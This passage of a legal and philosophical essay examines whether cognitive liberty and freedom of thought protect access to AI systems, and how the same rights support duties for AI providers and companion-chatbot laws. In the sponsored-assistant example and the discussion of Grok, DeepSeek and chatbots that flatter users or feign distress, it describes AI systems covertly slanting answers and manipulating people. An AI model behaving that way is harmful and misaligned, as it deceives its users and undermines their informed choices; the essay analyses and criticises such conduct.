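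Sententia (2004), in *Neuroethical Considerations*, extended the idea from drugs to technologies that monitor or change the brain. *On Neurorights* quotes her definition: "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process". The word "electrochemical" suits pills and implants better than chatbots, which affect the brain only as books and conversations do.

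Bublitz gave the idea a more precise legal form in 2013. According to Bestgen in *Neurolaw*, he defined it as a right both to use neurotechnology to change one's own mental states and to decline it. *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology* (Ienca and Andorno, 2017) proposed four new human rights: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Bublitz has criticised proposals of this kind. According to *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy*, cognitive liberty in Ienca and Andorno's scheme lets people refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and should in principle also include equal access to ethical neurotechnology.

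For the legal scholar Nita Farahany, cognitive liberty itself includes a right to use technologies that alter one's own mind, as well as a right to refuse them. She also considers technologies other than brain devices, describing people as porous to "all modes of technology" that interpret and change how they think and feel. That description would include AI.

These scholars agree on the right to refuse, but the right to use is more controversial, and the right to receive is more controversial still. An outsider who wants a restricted model may therefore have a good claim against a law that forbids a willing developer to supply it, but has a much weaker claim against a developer that prefers not to supply it.

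### Why inner thought has absolute protection

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, guarantees freedom of thought. *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought* (Ligthart, Bublitz et al., 2022) identifies at least three protections in it. No one may force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts, or impermissibly alter their thoughts. On the dominant reading, these protections are absolute. In Thomson's terms, every infringement is also a violation, because no reason could justify it. Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's expert on freedom of religion or belief, wrote in the 2021 report *Freedom of thought* that states "legally cannot ever interfere" with this freedom.

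The rules change once a person expresses a thought. A state may limit speech or the outward practice of a religion if the limit is set by law and is necessary to protect such things as public safety or the rights of others.

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 already reflects this distinction. Nasseri's *The Vulnerabilities of Being Human* reports a lecture by Bublitz on how its drafters came to include freedom of thought. The Lebanese philosopher and diplomat Charles Malik played a crucial part by arguing that the Declaration should name it explicitly. He warned that modern states were threatening people's intellectual independence through psychological, economic and social pressure. Bublitz argues from the archives that the drafters did not want freedom of thought balanced against state interests. They never settled what counts as a thought, and for decades this hardly mattered,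 because no one could directly access another person's thoughts.

In *Freedom of Thought and the Structure of American Constitutional Rights*, the American constitutional scholar Marc Jonathan Blitz (2021) collects several reasons for making the protection of thought absolute. Speech can defame or threaten people, but a thought that stays in someone's head does not conflict with anyone's rights in that way. Inner thought is also a last refuge, because people whom a government has silenced can still think freely unless it controls their thoughts too. Finally, governments once had no way to enter people's heads, so a law that replaces this natural barrier should perhaps be just as complete.

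An absolute right to freedom of thought has to be narrow. If every influence on a person's mind infringed it, advertising would be illegal. Ligthart (2025), in *What is Thought, or what Should it Be?*, would limit the right to sufficiently important thoughts. The European Court of Human Rights has held that freedom of thought covers only views with a certain "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance". A person's political convictions would qualify, but a preference for tea over coffee probably would not. Bublitz would include almost any thought and limit the right by the seriousness of the interference. *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* (2025) instead argues for a few exceptions that would leave the essence of the right intact.

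A typical restriction on AI does not force anyone to reveal their thoughts or punish anyone for having them, so a user would have to argue that it alters their thoughts. Taking away an AI system may well change what someone thinks, but so can closing a library, and no one has treated that as an infringement of the absolute right to freedom of thought. A user has a better argument if they say that thinking with the system is itself a protected form of thought, though that argument has its own problems.

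### Blitz's core and periphery

In *Freedom of Thought for the Extended Mind*, Blitz (2010) asked whether the US Constitution limits the government's power over technologies that improve thinking. His examples were neurofeedback devices, which show people their own brain activity so they can learn to change it, and psychiatric drugs that people might take to overcome shyness or concentrate better. He argued that reshaping one's own thinking biologically is one form of a more general power that belongs to individuals, not officials. Despite the article's title, this argument doesn't need the extended mind thesis, because a pill can change how someone thinks without being part of their mind.

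Blitz's later work explains how strong the right would be. American courts protect some of what a right covers more strongly than the rest. Freedom of speech, for example, covers both political debate and advertising but protects political debate more strongly. He expects freedom of thought to work similarly, with a strongly protected core and a less protected periphery. Forced brain surgery to change someone's thinking would fall in the core, where protection is close to absolute. Government limits on tools that enhance thinking would usually fall in the periphery if they were imposed for health or safety reasons.

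A government acting in the periphery would still have to justify itself. Blitz suggests that it might have to achieve its aim in the way that leaves people freest to shape their own minds. This is a version of what American lawyers call intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, under which a restriction stands only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

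The government's motive can move a restriction from the periphery into the core. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court barred the state from punishing a man merely for having obscene films at home. It held that a government may not base a law on "the desirability of controlling a person's private thoughts". By this reasoning, limiting an AI model because it can find weaknesses in hospital computers falls in the periphery, but limiting the same model because its users become more critical of the ruling party falls in the core and is probably unlawful.

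Blitz wants a periphery for a practical reason. If freedom of thought offered only absolute protection, judges would have to either bar all regulation of thinking tools or leave those tools unprotected. They would probably leave them unprotected. Bublitz, who defends the absolute right, excludes such tools from it for much the same reason. As Blitz quotes him, governments need not ignore "imminent dangers of psychoactive substances".

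American courts have read the *Stanley* right narrowly. The Supreme Court later held that the right did not let people bring obscene material home from elsewhere and did not cover child pornography. In *Doe v. City of Lafayette* (2004), a convicted sex offender argued that a city had banned him from its parks only because of his thoughts about children he had watched there. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the right covers "mere thought, and not thought plus conduct", and that going to the park was conduct.

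A right based on *Stanley* would fit an open-weight model on the user's own machine better than a hosted assistant. It might protect someone who already has the model at home while letting the government stop others from distributing it. But the comparison only partly helps the user because, unlike watching a film at home, running an AI model there can affect people outside, for example by sending a thousand emails.

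### The dilemma for AI

This ability to affect other people creates a dilemma for anyone who wants freedom of thought to protect AI use absolutely. Suppose thinking with an AI system counts as thought and belongs to the absolute core, where no reason can justify interference. A user whose system can write and run code could then use it to break into a hospital's computers, and no government could take the system away. Hardly anyone would accept this, so either this use of AI falls outside the core or the core is not absolute.

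The user might reply that unaided thoughts also lead to crimes, yet the law punishes people for committing burglary, not for imagining it. Perhaps the law could treat AI the same way, protecting the thinking people do with a system while regulating what the system does in the world. This distinction works well for much everyday use. Someone who talks through a divorce with a chatbot, or tries out an argument they will never publish, is doing something close to private reflection.

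It works less well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. An agent may reason for a few seconds, run a command, read the result and reason again, so a government has little time to step in between the thinking and the act. The text itself can also be dangerous, because other people can use it in a way they can't use someone's private thoughts. A working program for attacking a power station, for example, is ready to use as soon as the model has written it. Blitz raises a similar worry about criminals who plan together through devices connected to their brains. The police can read planning emails with a warrant, and he doubts that moving the same conversation to a new device should stop them from reading it.

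The other response is to accept that the core has exceptions, but exceptions made for AI could come to apply to thinking inside people's heads. If a state may stop thinking on a laptop because it is dangerous, and location makes no moral difference, the state could claim the same power over dangerous thinking in the brain once it has the technology. People who care about freedom of thought therefore have a good reason to leave most AI use outside the core, even if they also care about access to AI.

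The reasons for protecting thought absolutely also give less support to protecting AI use. The argument that thought is harmless does not cover AI systems that act, because they can harm others. The argument from refuge is weaker because a person without an AI system can still think in silence, though it keeps some force for someone like Otto, whose silent thinking has come to depend on a device. No one has an AI system by nature, so a law that restores natural protections would not have to provide one. Blitz makes this last point about mind-altering technologies in general.

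Crutchfield argues in *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying* that protecting one person's cognitive liberty undermines other people's ability to exercise theirs. Strong protection against influence, for instance, would limit how people can use their own minds to argue, teach and persuade. A campaigner who uses an AI model to write a different message for each of ten thousand voters is exercising cognitive liberty, but the voters may feel that the campaigner is interfering with theirs.

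This leaves most AI use in the periphery, where it has some protection that a government can override if its reasons are good enough.

### Reasons a state can give

Lawrence (2025), in *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, finds that legal scholars have written a great deal about what cognitive liberty covers and little about what could outweigh it. He lists five interests that American courts have accepted in other disputes and that a state might invoke here:

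- protecting children's physical and psychological well-being
- protecting public health
- preventing addiction
- protecting the privacy of the home
- promoting public safety

Lawrence wants to help cognitive liberty succeed. He imagines a judge deciding whether patients may use MDMA in mental health treatment. The judge may refuse out of worry that agreeing would give everyone a right to any drug for any purpose. If the judge can see that a state interest would defeat the extreme claims, the judge will be less afraid to accept the modest one. A claim to use an AI tutor could benefit in the same way, since a judge could grant it without suggesting that anyone has a right to a model that helps people make weapons.

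He also shows how unsettled these interests are. Courts accept that states may protect children from psychological harm, but a state could try to stretch "children" to age 25 by arguing that the brain is still maturing. It is unclear whether the interest in preventing addiction extends beyond drugs to products such as social media, and who decides what counts as psychological harm. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual did not recognise addiction to tobacco or gambling until 1980, so a state that had to rely on the manual in the 1970s could not have cited either as an illness. A state that wants to limit emotional dependence on chatbots could be in a similar position today.

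Lawrence mostly discusses harm to users themselves and mentions public safety only briefly. His questions are therefore a better guide to rules for companion chatbots than to rules for models that can help attack computer networks. To restrict those models, the state can rely on its interest in public safety, which courts have long accepted, and the argument will be mostly about evidence.

Lawrence also warns against making the right too strong. In the early twentieth century, in cases such as *Lochner v. New York*, the Supreme Court struck down laws that protected workers because it thought they violated freedom of contract. Lawrence fears a "cognitive Lochnerism", in which courts would use freedom of the mind to strike down laws that protect people from powerful companies.

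### Cutting off a reasoning environment

Bye and Kuhlmann take the user's perspective and write mainly about rules and product designs meant to stop people from treating chatbots as human, not about bans on access. But they draw a general principle from cognitive liberty. They think an institution that disrupts a system people are actively reasoning with, even if the system only supports their thinking, owes those people an explanation of what it is doing, to whose thinking and why. It should also explain how the people affected can consent or object.

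Bye and Kuhlmann note that some neurodivergent people report thinking more easily with an AI system than in conversation with other people. They don't have to watch faces, guess at implied meanings or hide how they normally behave, and the system doesn't get tired. When a company shortens long conversations, most users may notice a small inconvenience, but these users lose one of the few settings in which thinking comes easily. Bye and Kuhlmann complain that institutions carefully count the harm from people becoming too attached to AI, but not the harm from ending useful conversations.

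Human rights law weighs such losses with a proportionality test. A restriction passes if it has a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does no more harm than good. Suppose a law ended every chatbot conversation after an hour to prevent dependence. The aim is legitimate, but the law might still fail the requirement of necessity if a limit that users could switch off, or one that applied only to people showing signs of dependence, would work about as well. Bye and Kuhlmann make a similar point about addictive medicines. Most people who take them do not become dependent, so doctors assess each patient rather than presume that everyone is compromised.

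A critic could object that almost anything can be part of a person's reasoning environment. People think with the help of colleagues, quiet rooms and favourite cafés, and a council that closes a café for hygiene reasons does not seem to infringe anyone's liberty of mind. Proportionality partly answers this, because small losses need only small justifications. But it also means that users who can easily switch to another system could not demand much justification for a restriction. The principle best protects people who depend on a hosted assistant every day and cannot easily replace it. It does not protect the outsider who has never used a restricted model, because they have no active reasoning environment to disrupt. The outsider needs the broader right of access that Farahany defends.

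### Drug, book or assistant

Drug users were the first to claim cognitive liberty, so their experience in court suggests how AI users might fare. Courts have rarely accepted cognitive liberty itself as grounds for a claim. In three cases between 1990 and 2003, the US Supreme Court limited the forced medication of prisoners and defendants, but its majorities avoided discussing freedom of thought. Blitz notes that they relied instead on the drugs' physical side effects, the right to refuse medical treatment and the right to a fair trial.

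Blitz, in *Cognitive Enhancement and American Constitutional Law* (2021), gives two reasons why American courts may also resist a right to take drugs that improve thinking. First, the safety risks are hard to separate from the liberty, because the same chemical produces both the mental change and the danger. Second, American law has long treated books and drugs differently, and judges often follow tradition even when two things serve the same purpose. However, past defeats may make the claim look weaker than it is. Lawrence cites the legal scholar David Pozen's finding that promising early challenges to US drug laws failed largely for trivial reasons, such as arguments that lawyers forfeited.

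Drug users have done better when they relied on other rights. In *Ravin v. State* (1975), the Alaska Supreme Court protected adults' use of small amounts of marijuana at home because of the privacy of the home. It denied that anyone has a fundamental right to the drug. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not exempt members of the Native American Church from a general ban on peyote. Congress responded in 1993 with a law that gave religious practice more protection, and in 2006 the Court applied it in favor of a small church whose members drink a hallucinogenic tea as a sacrament. Mexico's Supreme Court came closer to cognitive liberty. In a series of rulings up to 2018, it held that a complete ban on adults' recreational use of cannabis violated the right to develop one's personality freely.

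The American church won because Congress had passed a law, and Blitz expects legislatures to remain important. He calls the protections they can create "quasi-constitutional" rights. Montana's right-to-compute law is an attempt at something similar for computing. But legislatures can also be unsympathetic. Walsh (2016), in *Psychedelics and Cognitive Liberty*, thought British drug policy was so hostile that underground movements might be the only way to secure cognitive liberty there in the near future.

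AI resembles a drug mainly when people become dependent on it or when it changes their mood without their noticing. Otherwise the comparison is poor. A drug acts chemically, and the person who takes it cannot read the effect and decide whether to accept it, whereas a chatbot's user can read and doubt an answer, as with a book, and ask for reasons. The Supreme Court has extended the freedom to read books to playing video games, so a medium can qualify even if it is new or interactive. Comparing AI to a library rather than to LSD therefore makes a better case for people who use it to learn, reflect or look things up.

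When an AI system acts for its user, it is more like a human assistant. Freedom of thought does not entitle a person to employ an accountant who falsifies records, even if the accountant helps the person think better. The law also sets conditions on who may practise medicine or fly a plane, regardless of what customers want. There is a case for regulating AI agents in the same way when they move money or run code on other people's computers.

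One system can be all of these, so a rule that fits one use may be wrong for another. But a developer can often separate the uses, for example by offering a model that discusses code but cannot run it or send anything. A chemist cannot similarly make a dose of LSD that changes what someone perceives without affecting how they drive. Blitz's worry about entangled safety and liberty is therefore less serious for AI than for drugs. If removing a model's ability to act would deal with the danger, a government would find it hard to show that banning the model outright was necessary. It would have a much better case if the model's text were dangerous by itself, because then no version of the model could help its user think about the subject without also giving them the means to do harm.

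## How the same rights support restrictions on AI companies

If an AI system is part of someone's mind, and people have a right against interference with their minds, that right also binds the company that runs the system. Legislatures rarely ban a model, but a company can change a hosted assistant every week without telling anyone. A hidden update, an inserted advertisement or a slanted answer may then alter the user's mind without their consent. Premises 1 and 2 therefore support rules for AI companies as well as complaints against governments.

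In *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, Radsch (2026) expects public relations firms and politicians to pay for influence over what AI systems tell people. Some systems already give slanted answers. The chatbot Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The Chinese model DeepSeek adjusts its answers to fit Communist Party policy, as Chinese law requires, so governments can also cause this kind of interference.

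### Extended thought manipulation

Adam Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, asks when changing an external part of someone's mind violates their freedom of thought. In his view, a change does so if it causes the person to acquire a non-autonomous belief or desire, or if it removes or blocks an autonomous one in a way that bypasses the person's own thinking. Following the philosopher Alfred Mele, he counts a belief as non-autonomous if the person's own faculties played no proper part in acquiring it and they cannot easily give it up. He allows that there may be other ways to violate freedom of thought.

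His examples feature a future Otto with a brain implant that stores his plans online and returns them when he tries to remember:

- **Complete bypassing.** A software update adds public holidays to Otto's stored calendar without his knowledge, so he gains beliefs he did nothing to acquire.
- **Partial bypassing.** The company gives Otto too little time and information to understand an update, and he accepts it on trust. The implant then adds suggestions about late-opening shops and new documentaries, and he begins to lose track of which plans are his own.
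- **Deletion.** An algorithm erases details that it classifies as unimportant, and the company has not properly explained how it chooses them.
- **Blocking.** A newer implant suggests connections between Otto's memories. He knows how it works, but the suggestions interfere with the slow, unconscious thinking that would have given him insights of his own.

Adam Carter uses implants in his cases to make them vivid, but he thinks the same things could happen through a smartphone if the extended mind thesis is true.

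Some of Adam Carter's verdicts seem too strong. Few people would say that adding public holidays to a calendar violates a human right, let alone one that international law treats as absolute. The example may not meet his own conditions, since Otto could presumably delete a holiday once he noticed it. Carter's verdict on the blocking case would also apply to many useful tools, because any assistant that answers quickly may prevent an insight the user would have reached more slowly. His account is more helpful for identifying how a company could interfere than for judging how serious the interference is.

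### Mental harm and the priority of the person

Cassinadri's requirement of mental harm helps separate serious cases from minor ones. A significant influence that bypasses someone's reasoning but causes no mental harm violates only their cognitive liberty, so silently correcting a calendar would leave their mental integrity intact. To illustrate what makes an influence significant, Cassinadri says that wearing a perfume that slightly affects other people's moods is permissible, but wearing one that makes everyone fall in love with you would not be.

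A device that has become part of someone's mind and self may also manipulate that person, so Cassinadri ranks protecting the biological person above protecting the device. He reasons that the device matters morally only because of the person it serves. If it manipulates that person, it undermines the reason for protecting it.

Under this ranking, a company can't defend a manipulative feature by arguing that it has become part of users' minds. If a provider finds that its assistant flatters people into bad decisions and removes the flattery, the update changes something users think with, but protecting them from manipulation takes priority. However, a regulator who dislikes an assistant could misuse the same ranking by calling the assistant manipulative and removing it while claiming to protect users.

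### A sponsored assistant

Suppose Ruth has used a hosted assistant every day for two years. It has saved details of her income, debts and plans, and she works through every large purchase with it. Suppose also that the assistant meets the conditions of premise 1. A bank then pays the company to favour its loans, and the company quietly changes the assistant. When Ruth compares five loans, the assistant now ranks the bank's loan first more often than it should.

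A labelled advertisement beside the answer would be different. Adam Carter discusses a television series in which holograms on buildings show passers-by personalised advertisements. He does not count these as the kind of manipulation he describes, because they nudge people without causing them to believe or endorse anything. Ruth could likewise see the label and discount the advertisement.

He classifies a hidden change by what the company does. Adding "prefers this bank" to Ruth's saved memories would be complete bypassing, because she would acquire an extended preference she had no part in forming. Erasing her note that a friend had trouble with the bank would be deletion. Keeping the note but stopping the assistant from bringing it up would be blocking. If the company had instead mentioned "partner content" in a notice that Ruth had to accept within seconds to continue working, the case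 would resemble Otto's rushed update.

The slanted ranking is harder to classify because Ruth reads it and thinks about it before she believes it. A critic could call this ordinary deception, like that of a shop assistant who hides a commission. Ruth would also drop the belief if she learned about the payment, so it may not be a belief she cannot easily give up. But while the payment stays secret, she has no reason to reconsider it.

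On Cassinadri's account, the hidden payment bypasses Ruth's reasoning without her informed consent, so the remaining question is whether she suffers mental harm. An expensive loan is a financial harm rather than a mental one. A single biased recommendation for running shoes would probably violate only her cognitive liberty. But if Ruth relies on the assistant to compare loans and it can no longer do so fairly, she has lost part of her ability to compare them, even if she never feels distressed.

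This last step depends on the extended mind thesis. If the assistant only supports Ruth's thinking, as the embedded view holds, the company has still wronged her by deceiving her and giving her a faulty tool. The two views differ most before Ruth asks a question. On the extended view, editing her saved memories can change her mind immediately, but on the embedded view her mind stays the same until she reads something the assistant produces.

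### What the companion chatbot rules require

Existing laws that protect users from their own AI systems mostly concern companion chatbots, which can sustain something like a personal relationship with a user. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) lists eight US states that had passed such laws by June 2026. These laws do not depend on the extended mind thesis.

Two of these laws require help for adults in crisis as well as for children. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* bars companion chatbots from engaging with users unless the operator maintains and publishes a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts, along with a similar referral.

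The two laws differ more in how often operators must notify adults. New York operators must tell every user that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California requires this notice for adults only when a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. By default, operators there must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

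California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law imposes time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Developers must also assess the risks to children and submit to an independent audit (Marc Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

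New York followed in October with the State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars twelve kinds of features for users under 18, including flattery, personal opinions, claims to have human emotions and encouragement to keep conversations secret. It applies to almost any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it covers general assistants as well as companions. Systems for research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics.

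One of the twelve features is especially relevant to premise 1. With minors, a chatbot may not use information about their health or personal matters that they shared more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. An assistant could not remind a seventeen-year-old of a personal plan she shared last week, although Otto's notebook does this for him. The rule will prevent an extension of the mind from forming for most young people, and it may take one away from a teenager who already relies on such memories.

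The New York law's reach is unclear. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted by Marc Levy, says its broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." An assistant that tells a student her essay is good might be giving an honest assessment, a personal opinion or flattery.

Other rules focus on how a service keeps people using it, like China's 2026 ban on designing services to create emotional dependence. Washington, Oregon, Georgia and Connecticut forbid manipulative designs for known minors, such as a chatbot that pretends to be upset when a child tries to log off.

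California's 2025 law and both New York laws have no rule about paid recommendations, so they would not stop the company from favouring Ruth's bank. Alston & Bird report that US officials already apply general laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices to AI, so Radsch overstates the gap in complaining that there are no clear restrictions on how companies interfere with people's mental autonomy. Ruth might have a complaint under those general laws, but it would concern deception, not interference with her mind.

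### Protecting children without overruling adults

Children have a strong claim to protection because they are still developing the abilities they need to judge a chatbot's influence. Cassinadri's concept of mental harm includes damage to the development of a mental ability, so a product could harm a child by preventing a skill from forming. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who helped write Adam's Law, says in a California State Senate press release that these platforms "are designed to create dependency". If she is right, a child's decision to keep using one is poor evidence that it is good for the child.

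The need for protection does not justify every measure. California's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which the governor vetoed, would have barred children's access to companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Requiring companies to prevent such harms leaves children with more access than a ban does. Cassinadri discusses the concern that people who know others can observe their mental lives will censor themselves. If chatbots alert parents, a teenager who fears a parent's reaction may stop telling the chatbot about suicidal thoughts, and the alert would then fail in some of the cases where it is most needed.

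The case for a referral is also strong for an adult in crisis. A suicidal crisis may pass but death is irreversible, and the person can continue the conversation after a referral. Cassinadri's right to mental integrity also has a positive side that includes access to mental health care. Ending the conversation would be much harder to justify, because it could leave the person with no one to talk to, and neither state's crisis law explicitly requires it.

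Competent adults can object that they did not ask for protection. An adult in New York who knows that a companion is a machine still gets the reminders. In California, an operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's time limits to adults too.

John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good, but he would have allowed someone to stop a person from stepping onto a bridge they did not know was unsafe. Requiring a company to disclose a sponsor is a milder measure of the same kind, because it tells Ruth something she would want to know before choosing a loan and overrules only the company. Forbidding adults to use a flattering AI companion that they understand and want, however, would clearly be paternalistic.

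New York's new law is less restrictive. Adults may still use flattering companions, but only after the operator has checked their age, and they cannot simply declare themselves adults. To limit the loss of privacy, the law requires operators to offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator. Operators must also generally delete the information collected for the check immediately. The age check burdens adults, but the law lets them choose what kind of conversation to have.

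Supporters of stronger rules can reply that flattery and feigned distress also work on adults, and that someone who has become dependent may sincerely insist they are fine. But regulators cannot infer from long use that someone has lost control. A better approach for adults is to ban designs that work by deceiving them and to make time limits optional. If a rule leads companies to remove companion features, as major platforms in China did, competent adults lose something they may have chosen with full knowledge.

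### Consent through the tool

Consent is supposed to separate help from interference, but Ruth might ask the assistant itself whether she should accept an update. If the company has already slanted the assistant, the assistant's advice will influence whether she lets the company change it again. The extended mind thesis makes this problem worse, because if the assistant is part of Ruth's mind, the company has already altered part of the mind she uses to decide whether to consent.

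Agreeing to an update also does not mean agreeing to everything in it. Adam Carter holds that although Otto accepted his update, Otto consented only as far as he understood it. A company that wants real consent should therefore explain a change before making it and give users time to decide. It should also ask for consent without relying on the assistant, such as through a plain message that Ruth can discuss with someone else.

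Matilda Carter's test of authenticity is a further check. It calls for reflection, which for AI users should include thinking about the change without the assistant, or with a different one. Someone who welcomes a sponsor's influence only while using the sponsored system has not given good evidence of agreeing to it. The check is least useful for people who can no longer think well about the question without help, and they may need another person's advice.

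Consent may also not justify every change. Cassinadri thinks a patient may accept a slight personality change to relieve an illness, but may not give up the basic capacity to control their own mind. Ruth could therefore agree to see advertisements but could not validly agree to let a company control her desires. New York's new law also limits what people can agree to, by voiding contracts that make them waive liability for violations in exchange for access. Such a limit restricts users' choices a little but prevents companies from making everyone sign away their protection.

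### Duties for providers and control for users

A defender of user rights may accept that a company can stop running an assistant because it is too expensive. But permission to stop a service does not include permission to use it to alter the user's mind.

Anyone who accepts premises 1 and 2 should therefore accept that providers of hosted assistants have duties to their users. Providers should label paid influence and keep it out of saved memories, let users inspect and correct those memories, and give advance notice of changes that affect what people rely on. Urgent security repairs could be an exception, since announcing a weakness may help attackers, but the provider could still explain the repair afterwards.

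Radsch wants the law to go further and require AI agents to act in their users' best interests. Such a duty would prohibit the secret arrangement with Ruth's bank even if Ruth could not prove mental harm. It would also be easier to enforce than a right that applies only when an assistant is part of someone's mind, because a court would not have to examine how each customer uses the assistant. Ordinary principles of honesty and consumer protection support many of the same duties, so people who reject the extended mind thesis can accept those duties too.

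The argument also gives users a reason to prefer models they control. A company cannot secretly update an open-weight model on Ruth's machine or add a sponsor to her saved notes, unless she installs software that lets it. But the developer may have slanted the model during training, and Ruth may never notice. When a model runs locally, there is also no company that can refer a user in crisis to help or protect a child. A competent adult may reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a parent may prefer a hosted service that has these duties.

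## The objection that new rights are being multiplied without need

Users who want human rights law to protect their AI systems are asking to add to a list of rights that many lawyers already find too long. These lawyers worry about rights inflation, in which declaring too many things rights weakens all of them. Theilen (2021), in *The inflation of human rights*, quotes the philosopher James Nickel's summary of the worry that too many rights would devalue "the currency of rights".

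The comparison with money is loose, because the right not to be tortured did not become easier to override when the UN General Assembly recognised a right to water in 2010. The more plausible political danger is that if a list contains many rights that no government fully honours, a government accused of torture can treat the whole list as a set of hopes. The philosopher Maurice Cranston made this complaint about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1967. He thought its false rights pushed the genuine ones into "the twilight world of utopian aspiration".

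Critics of rights inflation have proposed tests for deciding which claims are human rights, since counting rights doesn't show which ones to leave out. Human rights are those people have simply because they are human, so a claim that fails the tests may still deserve an ordinary law, like the state rules on companion chatbots.

### Tests for a human right

Cranston proposed three tests for a human right. It must be practicable, meaning it can be secured for everyone. It must be of paramount importance, so that denying it is a grave injustice. It must also be universal, belonging to people as human beings rather than as members of some class. His best-known example of a right that fails these tests is the Declaration's right to paid holidays. Many countries could not afford it in 1967, going without it is not a grave injustice, and only employees could hold it.

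By 1984, people had claimed human rights to tourism, to sleep and to coexistence with nature. In *Conjuring Up New Human Rights*, the lawyer Philip Alston (1984) warned that the General Assembly's authority to say what counts as a human right was in danger, and called for quality control. *Novel Neurorights* (Bublitz, 2022) lists several of the criteria Alston proposed for discussion. A new right should reflect a fundamentally important value, matter across very different cultures, and fit existing human rights law without merely repeating it. It should also be able to win very wide international agreement and be precise enough to show who owes what to whom.

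The General Assembly adopted similar criteria in 1986, and also asked for realistic means of putting each new right into effect. Jimoh (2024), in *The Status of "New Rights" Before the African Human Rights Commission*, counts more than fifty proposed rights that have not yet been recognised. Between 2010 and 2022, the Assembly recognised only two, the right to water and sanitation and the right to a healthy environment. So the official list has grown slowly, even if campaigners use the word "right" freely.

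In *On Human Rights* (2008), the philosopher James Griffin sought to limit the list of human rights by arguing that they protect agency, the capacity to choose a worthwhile life and pursue it. Agency requires that people can decide for themselves, that others do not block them, and that they have the minimum education, information and resources they need to choose and act. If a person could still live as an agent without something, it may be valuable, but there is no human right to it. Many philosophers find this account too narrow. Torture, for example, is wrong because of the pain it causes as well as the damage it does to people's agency.

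Tasioulas (2015), in *On the Foundations of Human Rights*, allows any universal human interest to support a right, including interests in health, friendship and play, but sets a threshold. The interest must be important enough, in each person's case, to impose duties on others. A proposed duty can fail in two ways:

- **Possibility.** Others must be able to fulfil the duty for everyone at once, which rules out a right to live in luxury. The duty must also suit the right-holder's own interests. No one can have a right to romantic love, because love that someone gave out of duty would not be worth having.
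- **Burden.** The duty must not cost other people too much or crowd out their rights. For this reason, Tasioulas doubts that there is a human right to the highest attainable standard of health care, though he accepts a right to a less demanding one.

Tasioulas does not settle these questions by adding up benefits. Taking people's organs by force might save more lives than it took, but no one has a right to another person's kidney. He also expects the answers to change with technology. There may now be a human right to reproductive help that includes IVF, although no one could have had a right to IVF before scientists developed it. AI's newness is therefore no reason to reject a right that involves it.

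### The dispute over neurorights

Lawyers and philosophers have argued about rights inflation most directly over neurorights, which are proposed rights protecting the brain and mind. Ienca and Andorno propose four. The Neurorights Initiative, whose members Bublitz thinks work in neuroscience, wants rights to personal identity, free will, mental privacy, equal access to mental augmentation and protection from algorithmic bias. Its advice apparently helped persuade Chile to amend its constitution.

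Bublitz wants the Initiative to stop lobbying. He adapts Occam's razor to say that "human rights should not be multiplied without necessity", which places the burden of persuasion on whoever proposes a new one. The Initiative argues that the Universal Declaration cannot deal with technology that hardly anyone imagined in 1948. Bublitz answers that its drafters wrote in general terms so that it would cover cases they had not foreseen, and that later treaties and interpretation have developed it further. He adds that a new human right always has a drawback, even if it requires no spending, because it takes a question away from democratic majorities.

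He also suspects the Initiative of treating the brain as special without good reason. Records of brain activity may be no more revealing than years of Google searches or a phone's location history. If so, existing privacy law should cover them along with other sensitive data.

All five proposals fail when Bublitz applies Alston's criteria. A right to free will is too vague, since philosophers have disagreed for centuries about what free will is. A right to mental privacy is clear enough but redundant, because the general right to privacy already implies it. The right to equal access to mental augmentation does not specify whether people are entitled to augmentation or only to equality. If they are entitled only to equality, a government could comply by denying augmentation to everyone. People in different cultures also disagree reasonably about enhancement, so Bublitz would rather let countries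 experiment than impose one global rule.

Bublitz's discussion of personal identity gives a reason to doubt that neurorights will protect AI use. The Initiative wants to stop technology from disrupting people's sense of self, and warns that devices could blur the line between a person's consciousness and outside inputs. Bublitz observes that, if the mind extends, smartphones may already blur that line. He asks whether the right would forbid people to merge with their devices, which would make it a duty rather than a right. A regulator could cite such a right to justify taking an integrated AI system away from a user who wants to keep it.

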